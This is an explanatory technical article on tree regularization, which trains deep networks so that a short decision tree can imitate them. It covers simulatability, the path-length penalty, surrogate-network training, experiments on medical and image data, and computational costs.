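# Tree regularization and training deep networks that people can simulate

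## What it means for a person to simulate a model

Tree regularization trains a neural network so that a small decision tree can reproduce most of its predictions. It adds a training penalty that grows with the size of that tree. Between two networks that predict about equally well, it therefore favours the one whose predictions a person could work out by hand from a few yes-or-no tests. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Beyond Sparsity* and tested it mostly on medical records. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, pursued the same goal without a formula for simplicity. They first collected models that were accurate enough, then timed people trying to predict the models' outputs and searched for the model that took people the least time.

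Both methods aim for simulatability, which is how readily a person can work out a model's prediction from its input. The idea comes from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton complained that papers called models interpretable without defining the term, and he tried to separate its meanings. In the strictest sense, a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". He distinguished this from two other kinds of transparency, in which a person understands each part of the model separately or understands the algorithm that trained it.

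What counts as "reasonable" is subjective, as Lipton admitted, but the limits of human patience and memory keep the range of possible answers fairly narrow. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses his three categories, and it caps a decision tree's depth to keep the tree simulatable.

### A tree with three questions

A decision tree is a flowchart. Each internal node tests one feature of the input, the result determines which branch to follow, and the leaf at the end of the path gives the prediction.

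*The power of simplicity* (Raab and Gigerenzer, 2015) describes how doctors at a Michigan hospital used a decision tree with three questions to decide whether a patient with chest pain should go to the coronary care unit or to a regular bed. Before that, they had been sending about 90% of such patients to the unit, when only about 25% had a heart problem that warranted it. The doctor first checks the electrocardiogram for a certain change in the "ST segment" and sends the patient to the unit if it is there. If it is not, the doctor asks whether chest pain is the chief complaint, and assigns a regular bed if it isn't. For the remaining patients, the doctor checks for any other warning factor, such as a past heart attack or the use of nitroglycerin for chest pain. Patients with at least one such factor go to the unit, and the rest go to a regular bed.

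To simulate this model, a person only has to answer its questions in order. They reach a leaf after one question for a patient with the ST change, and after three for a patient without it who came in complaining of chest pain and takes nitroglycerin.

The hospital had already tried a more elaborate tool, a chart of some 50 probabilities and a pocket calculator with a logistic regression, a formula that weights the patient's features, adds them up and turns the sum into a probability. It beat the doctors' own decisions, but they disliked using a tool they did not understand. According to Raab and Gigerenzer, the tree then had fewer misses and a better false-alarm rate than both the doctors and the regression. This result comes from one hospital, and Gigerenzer is a well-known champion of simple rules, so it may not hold elsewhere.

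Sometimes a short tree is a weak predictor. Wegwarth, Balzer and colleagues (2026), in *Translating predictive models into clinical practice*, built a three-question tree to predict delirium after surgery from the records of 61,150 patients in Berlin. Doctors would need to ask an average of 1.5 questions per patient. But the tree caught 32% of the patients who showed signs of delirium and correctly cleared 85% of the rest. The average of those two figures is 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

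Trees are not always easy to follow either. Lipton pointed out that a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also noticed that "easy to follow" can refer to the whole tree or to the path a single input takes through it. A full tree ten levels deep contains 1,023 tests, too many for anyone to hold in their head, but any one patient passes through only ten of them. Tree regularization measures the average path length, which is the number of tests a typical input passes through, so it reflects the ten tests much more than the 1,023.

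### Following a prediction and having it explained

Suppose the hospital had given its doctors only a list of the features that matter: the ST segment, the chief complaint and the other warning factors. The list would be correct, but a doctor still could not use it to decide where to send a patient with chest pain and a normal ST segment, because it leaves out the procedure for turning the features into an answer.

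In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021) draw a "stark distinction" between explanation and simulation. An explanation may name the important features, but to simulate a model, a person also needs the procedure that turns those features into a prediction. Much earlier work does not meet this standard. For example, some networks highlight the words in a text that their prediction depends on. These highlights can be useful, but a person cannot compute the output from them.

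The reason for the stricter requirement, that a person can simulate the model, is auditing. A clinician who can run the model by hand can change one input and see what happens, or check each step against what she knows. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who gets that treatment would have withheld it from the people it was saving. High accuracy on past records would not reveal the problem. A doctor stepping through a tree would see that the test for asthma led to a lower predicted risk, and might object.

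According to the forum post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, a simulatable model can be at most human-level, since otherwise a human could not go through its steps. That seems wrong as a general claim, because following a rule is much easier than finding it. The Michigan doctors could follow their tree, and its decisions were still better than the ones they had been making without it. The objection is stronger for tasks where every good procedure is long, since a simulatable model may be much less accurate there.

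### What a network computes, and what training rewards

A neural network is much harder for a person to simulate than a three-question tree. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. For their simplest demonstration, Wu and colleagues used a network with two inputs and layers of 100, 100 and 10 units. With a single output, one prediction takes 2 × 100 + 100 × 100 + 100 × 10 + 10 = 11,210 multiplications. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 31 hours to classify one point on a square. Networks that read sequences, such as a patient's hourly vital signs, would take even longer.

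Training sets the network's weights by repeatedly adjusting them in small steps to reduce the training loss, which measures how badly the network's predictions fit the known answers. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual choice is the logistic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual outcome. If a patient died and the network had predicted a 0.9 probability of death, the loss is 0.11. If it had predicted 0.1, the loss would be 2.30.

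Researchers need to score the finished model on data it has not seen, and accuracy can be misleading. In the Berlin delirium data, only 9% of patients were positive. A logistic regression reached 91% accuracy but identified 3% of the positive patients. A model that always predicted "no" would have roughly the same accuracy. The tree regularization papers therefore report AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not depend on the threshold between "yes" and "no".

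A regularizer is a penalty added to the training loss to favour models with some wanted property. With $W$ for all the network's weights, training then looks for the weights that minimize

$$\sum_{n} \text{loss}(y_n, \hat{y}_n(W)) + \lambda\,\Psi(W),$$

where $y_n$ is the true answer for example $n$, $\hat{y}_n(W)$ is the network's prediction and $\Psi(W)$ is the penalty. The number λ sets its strength. At λ = 0 only the fit counts, and at a very large λ the fit hardly counts at all.

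The two standard penalties both measure the size of the weights. L1 sums their absolute values, and L2 sums their squares. L2 pushes a weight toward zero less strongly as the weight gets smaller, so it leaves many small weights but few exact zeros. L1 pushes equally hard on small and large weights, so it makes many of them exactly zero, which removes those connections from the network.

Fewer or smaller weights don't necessarily make a network's logic simpler. L2 regularization shrinks weights, but this doesn't shorten the arithmetic, since multiplying by 0.01 is no quicker than multiplying by 5. L1 regularization does shorten it by setting some weights to zero, but what is left can still be hard to follow. For example, a network needs very few weights to separate high-risk from low-risk patients along a slanted line in a chart of age against blood pressure. A decision tree needs many tests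 to approximate the same line. Each test uses only one feature, so the tree's decision boundary (the surface where the answer changes) is axis-aligned, and it can only follow the slant as a staircase of horizontal and vertical pieces. A person could compute one short weighted sum directly, without a tree, but this stops being practical once several layers of sums feed into each other.

The L1 and L2 penalties can also change when a network's decision logic does not. In many common networks, halving a unit's incoming weights and bias and doubling its outgoing weights leaves the prediction for every input exactly the same, but generally changes both penalties.

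Wu and colleagues tested these penalties on a toy problem with 500 points in a square, divided into two classes by a parabola. They flipped some labels near the curve to encourage overfitting, then trained the network described above at many values of λ. No strength of L1 or L2 produced both good predictions and a small imitating tree. Strong penalties flattened the boundary into a nearly straight line, which predicted poorly. The measure favours their own method, since tree regularization minimizes the size of the imitating tree. Still, the result fits the argument, and they claim only that L1 and L2 sometimes make a network easier to interpret but don't guarantee it.

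### Picking a simple network instead of simplifying a finished one

Tree regularization assumes that training can produce many different deep networks with about the same accuracy. Perhaps people can follow at least one of them, and a suitable penalty could steer training towards it.

The first half of this is well established, but it proves less than it seems to. Some of the many solutions are the same network in disguise, with its units in a different order or its weights rescaled as above. What the method needs is networks that draw *different* boundaries and score about the same, with at least one simple boundary among them. Whether such a network exists depends on the data. Wu and colleagues say themselves that in many domains it may not, and that a strong penalty would then greatly increase the error. Their remedy is regional tree regularization, which asks for a separate small tree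 in each of several groups of inputs, such as different categories of intensive-care patients. (They keep a network at all because the plain decision trees they trained directly on the data were noticeably less accurate.)

The older alternative is to train the network as usual and fit a tree to it afterwards. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presents the classic version, an algorithm called TREPAN, which treats the network as a black box that can label any input. Ordinary tree-building algorithms run short of data near the bottom of the tree because few training examples reach those nodes. TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy all the tests leading to a node, gets the network's label for each, and chooses the node's test using at least 1,000 cases. It always expands the node where a split could most improve the tree's agreement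 with the network. To find that node, it multiplies the share of inputs that reach each node by the share of those on which the tree and network disagree.

Craven and Shavlik judged the extracted trees on accuracy, size (as a proxy for comprehensibility) and fidelity, the share of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same answer. Across four datasets, fidelity ranged from 86% to 96%, and no tree had more than 15 internal nodes. On heart-disease data, the network was right 84.5% of the time and the extracted tree 81.8%, compared with 71.0% for a tree that a standard algorithm learned directly from the data.

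Those numbers are less reassuring because the networks were tiny by later standards, with one hidden layer of at most 40 units. TREPAN's tests can also be compound, such as "at least two of these three conditions hold", so a tree with few nodes may still take some work to read. On a task of finding protein-coding regions in DNA, the average tree had 36 conditions in its 10 internal nodes.

The deeper limitation is that extracting a tree doesn't change the network. If ordinary training has produced a convoluted boundary, the tree must either grow large enough to match it or stay small and get parts of it wrong. Craven and Shavlik included a size limit partly because some networks may need very large trees for a close match. Wu and colleagues call the task "somewhat ill-posed" because ordinary training favors networks that fit the data, whether or not a small tree can match their boundaries.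 Tree regularization takes the tree's size into account during training, when it can still influence the weights.

### The four papers

Most of this work comes from Harvard, where Finale Doshi-Velez worked on both tree regularization and the user-study method. Mike Wu of Stanford led the tree regularization papers, with Michael Hughes (at Harvard, later Tufts), Sonali Parbhoo (at Basel, later Harvard) and Volker Roth of Basel. Doshi-Velez's co-authors on the user-study method were Isaac Lage, Andrew Ross and Samuel Gershman, all at Harvard, and Been Kim of Google Brain.

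*Beyond Sparsity* appeared at the 2018 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The human-in-the-loop paper followed later that year at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. It cites tree regularization as an example of optimizing a proxy, a quantity computed from the model that presumably tracks how interpretable people find it, and aims to measure people directly instead. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* appeared at AAAI in 2020. The long version, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021, covers the single-tree and regional methods and extends them to images.

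## Scoring a network by the decision tree that imitates it

The penalty in tree regularization is the size of a decision tree that imitates the network in training, the target network. Wu and colleagues compute it from a reference set, which is a collection of inputs from the training data:

1. Run the target network on every input in the reference set.
2. Turn each predicted probability into a yes or a no by comparing it with a cutoff, such as 0.5.
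3. Fit a decision tree that predicts those yes-or-no answers from the same inputs. This is the distilled tree.
4. Prune the tree by removing tests that don't improve its predictions on held-out data.
5. Count the tests each reference input passes through on its way to a leaf, and average the counts.

The result is the average path length, or APL. Step 3 uses scikit-learn, a standard Python library, which grows the tree from the top. At each node, it picks the test that best separates the yes answers from the no answers. It measures how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity, $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of yes answers. The impurity is 0 when all the answers in a group are the same and 0.5 when they are evenly split.

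Step 3 doesn't use the true labels. A tree fitted to them would be the same whatever the network's weights were, so the penalty would be constant and couldn't influence training.

The weights affect the APL only through the network's predictions, so rescaling them without changing any prediction changes the L1 and L2 penalties but not the APL. The APL can also be calculated for any network, including one trained with L1 or L2, so Wu and colleagues could compare all three penalties on one scale. However, step 2 discards the network's confidence, so a patient with a predicted risk of 0.51 and one with 0.99 both count as a yes.

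One of their distilled trees is small enough to check by hand. Wu and colleagues generated 100 sequences of 50 time steps, with 14 on-off features at each step, and trained a sequence-reading network on them with λ = 1,000. The distilled tree has three tests. Of the 5,000 inputs, 2,546 have the first feature off and leave after one test with a no. Another 1,744 leave after the second test, also with a no. The other 710 go through all three, and 587 of them get a yes. The APL is

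$$\frac{2546 \times 1 + 1744 \times 2 + 710 \times 3}{5000} = 1.63.$$

Wu and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they write that this tree recovers the process that generated the labels. The true label is yes when the first feature is on and a hidden process is in its first state. The tree has no access to the hidden state, so it uses the fourth and fifth features as signs of it. But the fourth feature is on only half the time in the first state, so the tree answers no for about half of the inputs whose true label is yes. The network gave the same answers as the tree on all 5,000 inputs, so it made the same mistakes.

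### The objective

The APL takes the place of the general penalty $\Psi(W)$, so training minimizes

$$\sum_{n} \text{loss}(y_n, \hat{y}_n(W)) + \lambda\,\Omega(W), \qquad \Omega(W) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{PathLength}(T_W, x_n),$$

where $T_W$ is the distilled tree for weights $W$ and $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the reference inputs. A network that gives every input the same answer has a distilled tree with no tests at all, so its APL is 0. Any other tree has an APL of at least 1, since every input has to pass the test at the top. The penalty alone would therefore favour a useless network, and only the prediction loss prevents that.

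Taken literally, the formula makes one more test on average worthwhile only if it lowers the total prediction loss by more than λ. Training doesn't follow this rule. On the synthetic sequences, a network that Wu and colleagues trained at λ = 7,000 still had an APL of 22.5, so its penalty was about 157,000. A network that predicted 0.5 for everything would have had no penalty and a total prediction loss of at most 5,000 × 0.69, or about 3,500. By the formula, this useless network is far better, but training settled on one with an AUC of 0.94. A likely reason is that training never uses the APL itself, which changes in jumps as the weights change, and instead follows an estimate from a second "surrogate" network. In practice, researchers treat λ as a setting to adjust, training networks at many values and then comparing their AUC and APL.

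### Why path length and not the number of tests

Suppose two trees each have three tests. The first is a chain in which 60% of inputs leave after one test, 25% after two and 15% after three, so its APL is 0.60 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 = 1.55. The second is balanced, so every input passes through two tests and the APL is 2. The trees have the same number of nodes, but a person who works through many inputs will do about a quarter fewer tests with the chain.

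Suppose the chain gets seven more tests, arranged in three levels, below a leaf that holds 2% of the inputs. Those inputs now go through six tests instead of three, but the APL rises by only 0.02 × 3 = 0.06.

| Tree | Tests in the tree | APL | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 3 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Balanced | 3 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Chain with seven extra tests for 2% of inputs | 10 | 1.61 | 6 |

Wu and colleagues chose path length with this last kind of tree in mind. They argue that counting nodes might penalize an accurate tree that handles most examples quickly and needs complicated logic for only a few outliers. The APL instead measures the average number of steps a person has to take per input.

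That is a good argument for someone who handles one patient at a time, but a weaker one for an auditor who wants to know everything the model might do. If each leaf counts as one rule, as in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025), the auditor must read eleven rules in the largest tree above and four in each of the others. The rare 2% may also be the unusual patients for whom a mistake is most likely, and their six tests count for very little in the APL.

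Wu and colleagues later tried penalizing the number of nodes. They used four public datasets, on bank marketing, telescope signals, incomes and wine quality, and scored predictions by F1, which combines the share of positives a model catches with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The node penalty did worse than the path-length penalty. As they increased it, networks tended to jump from accurate with long paths to inaccurate with short ones, with little in between. They suggest this is because a tree with few nodes can express less, and because the node count varies more than the average path length, which makes it harder for the surrogate network to estimate. The second explanation concerns the difficulty of training rather than the readability of the tree.

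### Settings that change the score

The same network can get quite different APLs depending on how one fits the tree. The minimum leaf size, the smallest number of reference inputs a leaf may contain, has the most obvious effect. A higher minimum stops the tree's growth sooner, which makes the tree shorter and its imitation of the network rougher. Wu and colleagues set no minimum on the parabola problem, 25 on the synthetic sequences, 1,000 on the sepsis and HIV records and 5,000 on speech.

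Their tree for predicting which sepsis patients die in hospital has a leaf with exactly 1,000 hourly records. The network gave one answer for 514 of them and the opposite answer for the other 486, but the tree gives all 1,000 the majority answer, so it disagrees with the network on nearly half. With a lower minimum leaf size, the tree might have split these records further, but the path would have been longer. An APL of 10 therefore doesn't mean the same thing on the sepsis data as on the parabola.

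Pruning matters because a tree can contain a test whose two branches lead to the same answer. Such a test changes no prediction but adds a step for every input that reaches it. Wu and colleagues work upwards from the leaves, try removing each node, and keep the change if the squared error on held-out data goes down. Holding out data leaves fewer examples for growing the tree, as Google's *Overfitting and pruning* points out. In the 2021 article, Wu and colleagues also fix the random seed, because tree-building software often considers a random subset of features and may return trees of different lengths for the same network.

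The reference set determines which inputs' paths count toward the score. In a sequence, each time step is a separate input, so a patient who stays 60 hours counts ten times as much as one who stays six. The distilled tree uses only the current hour's features, even though the network can carry over information from earlier hours.

The penalty also depends only on the network's predictions at the reference inputs. Unlike TREPAN, tree regularization doesn't generate new inputs, so the decision boundary can be arbitrarily convoluted between the reference inputs without increasing the penalty. If a hospital's patients differ from those in the training data, some might fall in these gaps.

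### The parabola

In the parabola experiment, the true boundary is $y = 5(x - 0.5)^2 + 0.4$, and the points above it, about 28% of the unit square, are positive. Wu and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in a band that reaches 0.2 above and below the curve, and held out 30% of the points for testing. They deliberately made the network too large for the problem.

A tree penalty could do well here because a small tree can approximate the parabola. Suppose a tree answers yes only if $y$ is above 0.49 and $x$ is between 0.24 and 0.76. These three tests define a box that extends to the top of the square and agrees with the parabola on about 93% of the area. If the tree tests $y$ first, its APL is about 1.9. The best horizontal line agrees with the parabola on only 78% of the area, hardly better than the 72% from answering no everywhere.

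The trained networks matched this description. As λ grew, the L1 networks' boundaries developed sharper corners and the L2 networks' boundaries became rounder, before both flattened out. The tree-regularized networks had boundaries made of horizontal and vertical pieces. At path lengths between 0 and 5, they had a higher AUC than the L1 and L2 networks.

This is a small test. With 500 points, the AUC comes from 150 held-out points (60 if the supplement's figure of 200 points is correct), and at that size an AUC near 0.9 can easily be off by 0.03 by chance. But an outside group, Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), repeated the experiment with 500 points and the same network in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*. They also found that only tree regularization gave both high accuracy and a small APL. This is stronger evidence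 because they were proposing a rival penalty, which did relatively poorly on this problem. On most of their other datasets, however, they couldn't get tree regularization to shorten the paths at all.

The parabola also suits the method because a box approximates it fairly well. The penalty favours axis-aligned boundaries whether or not the data have them.

### What a short path can hide

This bias is a drawback when the right boundary is diagonal, as with the rule "yes if $y$ is greater than $x$". A person can check that rule with one comparison, but an ordinary decision tree has to approximate the boundary with a staircase of splits on $x$ and $y$ separately.

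One way is to cut the square into quarters, which takes two tests per input. The top-left quarter is all yes and the bottom-right is all no, so half of the inputs need no more tests. The tree then cuts the other two quarters in the same way, and so on. The APL is 2 + 1 + ½ + ..., which never reaches 4. After six rounds the tree is wrong on less than 1% of the square and contains more than 150 tests, but an input goes through fewer than four of them on average.

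So a slanted boundary between two features raises APL much less than it raises the number of nodes. Its APL is still almost four times that of a vertical line, which needs one test, so the penalty pushes the network towards the vertical line even though a person would find both rules easy. Boundaries that combine many features can have a far higher APL. Adding a feature sometimes solves the problem. For example, if the data contain weight and height, adding body mass index turns a slanted or curved boundary into a single test.

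A tree can also use tests that weigh several features at once, as in the "oblique" trees of *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026). An L1 penalty keeps these tests short by pushing weights to zero. A test with only one nonzero weight left becomes an ordinary single-feature test, and a test with none can be removed.

When each test can be more complex, the number of tests is a poorer measure of how much work a person does. *Literati* (2026) describes trees in which each node applies a flexible function to one feature, which combines repeated splits into fewer nodes. On the parabola, one such node could check whether $x$ is between 0.24 and 0.76. The APL would fall from 1.9 to 1.5, but a person would still compare $x$ with two limits.

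Ordinary tests aren't equally hard either. The sepsis tree tests a patient's age and the base excess in the arterial blood, and each test adds one to the path, even though base excess requires a lab result. Some tests could count for more than others. Code on DagsHub computes the average depth of inputs in a tree with an optional weight for each feature, which is 1 by default. Someone would still have to choose the weights, and the APL avoids that by treating every test as equal.

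A path can also be too short to be useful. Schaaf and colleagues compared two distilled trees for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. One had an APL of 1 and only checked whether the mushroom had no odour. The other had an APL of 6.1 and showed which combinations of features led to each answer. They found the longer tree more informative, because the single test revealed little about the model as a whole. The one-test tree is ideal by the strict definition, since anyone can simulate it, but it gives an auditor little to examine.

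### Features that mean something, and images

None of this helps if the features mean nothing to the person. In the speech data, the features are coefficients that summarize the frequency content of the sound. A person can compare a coefficient with a threshold and reach the right leaf without knowing what the coefficient means. Lipton treated an intuitive meaning for each input as a separate requirement from simulatability, one that rules out some models with heavily engineered or anonymous features. Wu and colleagues list the need for interpretable features first among the limitations of their method.

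Images are the clearest case, since a single pixel means almost nothing by itself. In the 2021 article, Wu and colleagues used two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (items of clothing), resized to 32 by 32 pixels. They divided each image into a 2-by-2 grid of boxes, then a 4-by-4 grid, an 8-by-8 grid and so on, and averaged the pixels in each box. They fitted the distilled tree to these averages rather than to the pixels, so each test refers to a definite patch of the image. The target network still receives the raw pixels.

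Without any penalty, the network was more than ten percentage points more accurate than a plain decision tree on both collections. L1 and L2 had little effect until λ reached a critical value, where the network's accuracy fell to chance and its APL fell to 0. Tree regularization gave a more gradual trade-off. It was more accurate than the alternatives at low and middle path lengths, especially on clothing, and did about as well as the plain tree at high strengths.

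Wu and colleagues also took ten random images from each collection and drew on them the boxes that the distilled trees used. Stronger penalties left fewer boxes, often on the curve of a digit or part of a garment. Some boxes covered blank areas, which makes sense because an empty patch can help tell a 7 from a 9.

The pictures look sensible, but they are weak evidence that a person could simulate the classifier. They show where the tree tests the image, but a person would also need to know the thresholds and be able to judge average brightness by eye. The finest grid Wu and colleagues mention, 16 by 16, has boxes of only four pixels, which are hardly easier to interpret than single pixels. They call the experiment a first step and expect that simple boxes won't be enough for richer photographs, such as those in ImageNet. For those, someone would first have to extract features that people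 recognize, such as object outlines.

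## Making the tree penalty trainable

Training improves a network by following the gradient, which is a list of how quickly the loss rises or falls as each weight changes. The prediction loss has a useful gradient because a slightly different weight produces slightly different probabilities. The APL lacks one because a tiny change to one weight rarely changes any of the network's yes-or-no answers, so the distilled tree and its APL usually stay the same.

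For example, a model might have a single weight $w$ and answer yes when its input is above $w$. If the reference inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the distilled tree has one test for any $w$ between 1 and 4, so the APL is 1. When $w$ is above 4, every answer is no, and when $w$ is below 1, every answer is yes. In both cases the tree has no tests and the APL is 0. The APL is therefore constant except for jumps at $w$ = 1 and $w$ = 4. At $w$ = 2.5 its slope is zero, so the gradient doesn't show that raising $w$ past 4 would shorten the path.

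Wu and colleagues tried two kinds of method that don't need this gradient. One estimates slopes by making small changes to the weights and measuring the result. The other is direct search, such as the Nelder-Mead algorithm, which compares a set of trial points and moves the worst toward the better ones. They found that these methods either needed far too much computation or tended to get stuck in solutions that depended on the starting point. Their largest sepsis network has 41,400 weights, so changing the weights one at a time would take 41,400 tree fits for a single training step, and most of those trees would be the same as before.

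### Estimating the path length with a second network

Tree regularization solves this with a surrogate network, which takes all the target network's weights as one long list of numbers and outputs an estimate of the APL. The estimate changes smoothly as the weights change, so it has a gradient that training can use.

The surrogate needs its own training examples. Each one pairs a weight vector $W_j$ (a full list of the target network's weights) with its true APL, $\Omega(W_j)$, which someone has to compute by actually fitting a tree. With $\xi$ for the surrogate's own weights and $\hat{\Omega}$ for its estimate, Wu and colleagues minimize

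$$\sum_{j=1}^{J} \left(\Omega(W_j) - \hat{\Omega}(W_j, \xi)\right)^2 + \epsilon\,\lVert \xi \rVert_2^2.$$

The first term adds up the squared errors, and the second is an L2 penalty of strength $\epsilon$. Their surrogate has one hidden layer of 25 units. They typically used $J$ = 50 examples for toy problems and 100 for the medical and speech data.

The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Collect some starting examples. Draw random weight vectors, train a few copies of the target network without the penalty, and compute the APL for each set of weights.
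2. Train the surrogate on these examples.
3. Hold the surrogate fixed and take gradient steps on the target network, using the prediction loss plus λ times the surrogate's estimate.
4. Along the way, save the target network's weights and compute their true APL.
5. After a set number of epochs (passes through the training data), retrain the surrogate on the recent examples and go back to step 3.
6. When training ends, fit one last tree. This is the distilled tree that people read.

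On the medical and speech data, Wu and colleagues retrained the surrogate every 25 epochs, making 5,000 passes through its examples each time. They trained the sepsis and HIV networks for 300 epochs, so they retrained each network's surrogate about a dozen times.

The surrogate has only 25 units, but each connects to every weight in the target network, so the surrogate has at least 25 weights for each one in the target. The surrogate for the parabola network has about 285,000 weights, and the one for the largest sepsis network has more than a million. Measured by weights, the surrogate is much larger than the target network, although Wu and colleagues wrote that it would generally be much smaller.

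Fitting a million weights to 100 examples would normally lead to overfitting. It can work here because the surrogate only has to be accurate near the target network's current weights, and those weights change little between steps. In Wu and colleagues' plots, the estimated and true path lengths move together during training.

Those plots check the surrogate's estimate of the APL, but training uses the slope of that estimate. One hundred saved weight vectors cover at most 100 directions in a 41,400-dimensional space, so a surrogate could predict the APL perfectly along the path training has taken and still have an arbitrary slope in every other direction. The evidence that the slopes are useful is indirect. As λ rose from 0.01 to 2,000, the sepsis networks' path length, summed over five outcomes, fell steadily from 92 to 48, with fairly modest losses in AUC.

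### What goes wrong, and the remedies

*Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* reports problems with the earlier training procedure, which Wu and colleagues had called robust and efficient in 2017. Even with a single surrogate, the accuracy of the estimates was very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate (the size of each training step), and repeated runs often reached different solutions. The regional method needs a surrogate for every region (each group of inputs that gets its own tree), which made these problems worse and led to most of the remedies.

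The first problem is that the surrogate has very few examples early in training, because each training step yields only one new weight vector. The original remedy was to add the random weight vectors and extra copies in step 1. In 2017, Wu and colleagues reported that random weights and regular retraining greatly improved the estimates. By 2021, Wu and colleagues had concluded that the random weights and extra copies "introduced more noise than signal".

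Two things could plausibly explain the noise. A network with random weights makes arbitrary predictions, so its tree provides little information about the tree of a half-trained network. The extra copies may add noise because two of them can compute the same function with their units in a different order, and a surrogate that takes raw weights receives these as unrelated inputs that happen to have the same APL.

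The later remedy creates new examples close to the current network. Wu and colleagues take a weighted average of the recent weight vectors, using random coefficients that add up to 1. They then compute the true APL of this mixture and add both to the surrogate's examples. They make between 100 and 1,000 such mixtures.

The mixtures combine weight vectors that training has already visited, so they add no new directions. They also cluster near the average of those vectors. With 100 saved vectors and every set of shares equally likely, the mixtures are only about a tenth as spread out as the vectors themselves. They therefore train the surrogate more on the middle of the recent path than on its leading end, where the next step starts.

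Still, the estimates got better. *Regional Tree Regularization* compares the surrogate's errors with and without the mixtures, and with random and repeatable tree fitting, averaged over five runs of 500 epochs. The square root of the mean squared error gives a typical error in numbers of tests:

| Surrogate training | Mean squared error | Typical error (tests) | Largest squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
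| Without mixtures | 0.069 | 0.26 | 0.987 |
| With mixtures | 0.015 | 0.12 | 0.298 |
| Random tree fitting | 0.116 | 0.34 | 1.731 |
| Repeatable tree fitting | 0.024 | 0.15 | 0.371 |

No surrogate can predict the random differences between trees fitted to the same network. Fixing the random seed removes these differences and reduces the surrogate's mean squared error by almost 80%. But a single seed could favour the same features every time, so the paper suggests fitting several trees with a fixed set of seeds and averaging their path lengths instead.

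Pruning redundant branches also helps the surrogate, because networks with almost identical predictions then get similar path lengths. The regional paper lists pruning among its innovations, although Wu and colleagues had already used it in 2017 on every dataset except the parabola.

As the target network's weights change, older examples describe networks that no longer resemble it, so Wu and colleagues kept only a moving window of recent examples and retrained the surrogate on them. In the regional experiments, a small change to the weights could greatly change the tree for one region, so they retrained much more often, for instance every 50 gradient steps.

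A larger surrogate doesn't solve this. When Wu and colleagues used 100 hidden units instead of 25, the estimates were extremely accurate for a few iterations, then quickly got worse because the surrogate had overfitted to the weights it had just been trained on.

The last problem, which Wu and colleagues describe in the 2019 preprint of the journal article, is large learning rates. If each step moves the target network too far, its decision boundary can change completely from one step to the next. The APL then swings between high and low values, and the surrogate mostly memorizes the path lengths from the previous epoch. The remedy is to take smaller steps.

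The preprint tests the effect of removing remedies on a synthetic problem with 25 regions. Without the mixtures, the penalty had practically no effect, and the network learned the same boundary as an unpenalized one. Without pruning and fixed seeds, the boundary had strange shapes. With a large learning rate, it became trivial. Only the full set of remedies gave a boundary that was accurate and simple in each region. The comparison is visual and covers one toy problem. It also removes pruning and fixed seeds together, so it can't show how much each of them matters.

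Wu and colleagues also trained ten networks on the synthetic sequences at λ = 1,000, each from a different random start. Seven gave the three-test tree with an APL of 1.63. Two of the others gave similar trees, with some extra branches but the same features. Wu and colleagues describe the tenth tree the same way, but it starts with the fourteenth feature and also tests the thirteenth, and both are pure noise. It outputs yes for 99 of the 5,000 inputs, compared with 587 for the three-test tree. At λ = 0.01, the trees varied widely in size and shape.

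The effect of a given λ is hard to predict too. A network with 25 hidden units had the three-test tree at λ = 1,000, while one with 20 hidden units still had an APL of 22.5 at λ = 7,000. For the four public datasets, Wu and colleagues tried 20 values of λ, training from three starts for each.

### Running costs

On the speech data, Wu and colleagues report that an epoch took 2,116 seconds with L2 and 3,977 seconds with tree regularization, including the time to train the surrogate. They retrained the surrogate only once every 25 epochs, so they spread the extra 1,861 seconds over 25 epochs, for an average of about 2,191 seconds per epoch, 4% more than L2.

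They say that tree regularization takes less than twice as long as L2, but their sepsis figures don't fit this. An epoch took 822 seconds without tree regularization and 2,015 seconds with it, about 2.5 times as long. If the extra time were spread over 25 epochs in the same way, the average would be about 870 seconds per epoch, which is still a small increase.

These timings are for networks with ten hidden units, on a single ordinary processor. The main sepsis results come from networks with 100 hidden units, which have 41,400 weights instead of 1,440. The surrogate's input is therefore about 29 times as long, and the published figures don't show how much longer its training takes.

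The critical-care timings in *Regional Tree Regularization* separate the parts of the cost:

| Method | Ordinary epoch | Making 1,000 mixtures and computing APLs | Training the surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 2.39 s | none | none |
| One tree for all patients | not given separately | 5.90 s | 21.42 s |
| A tree for each of five regions | not given separately | 6.60 s | 39.88 s |

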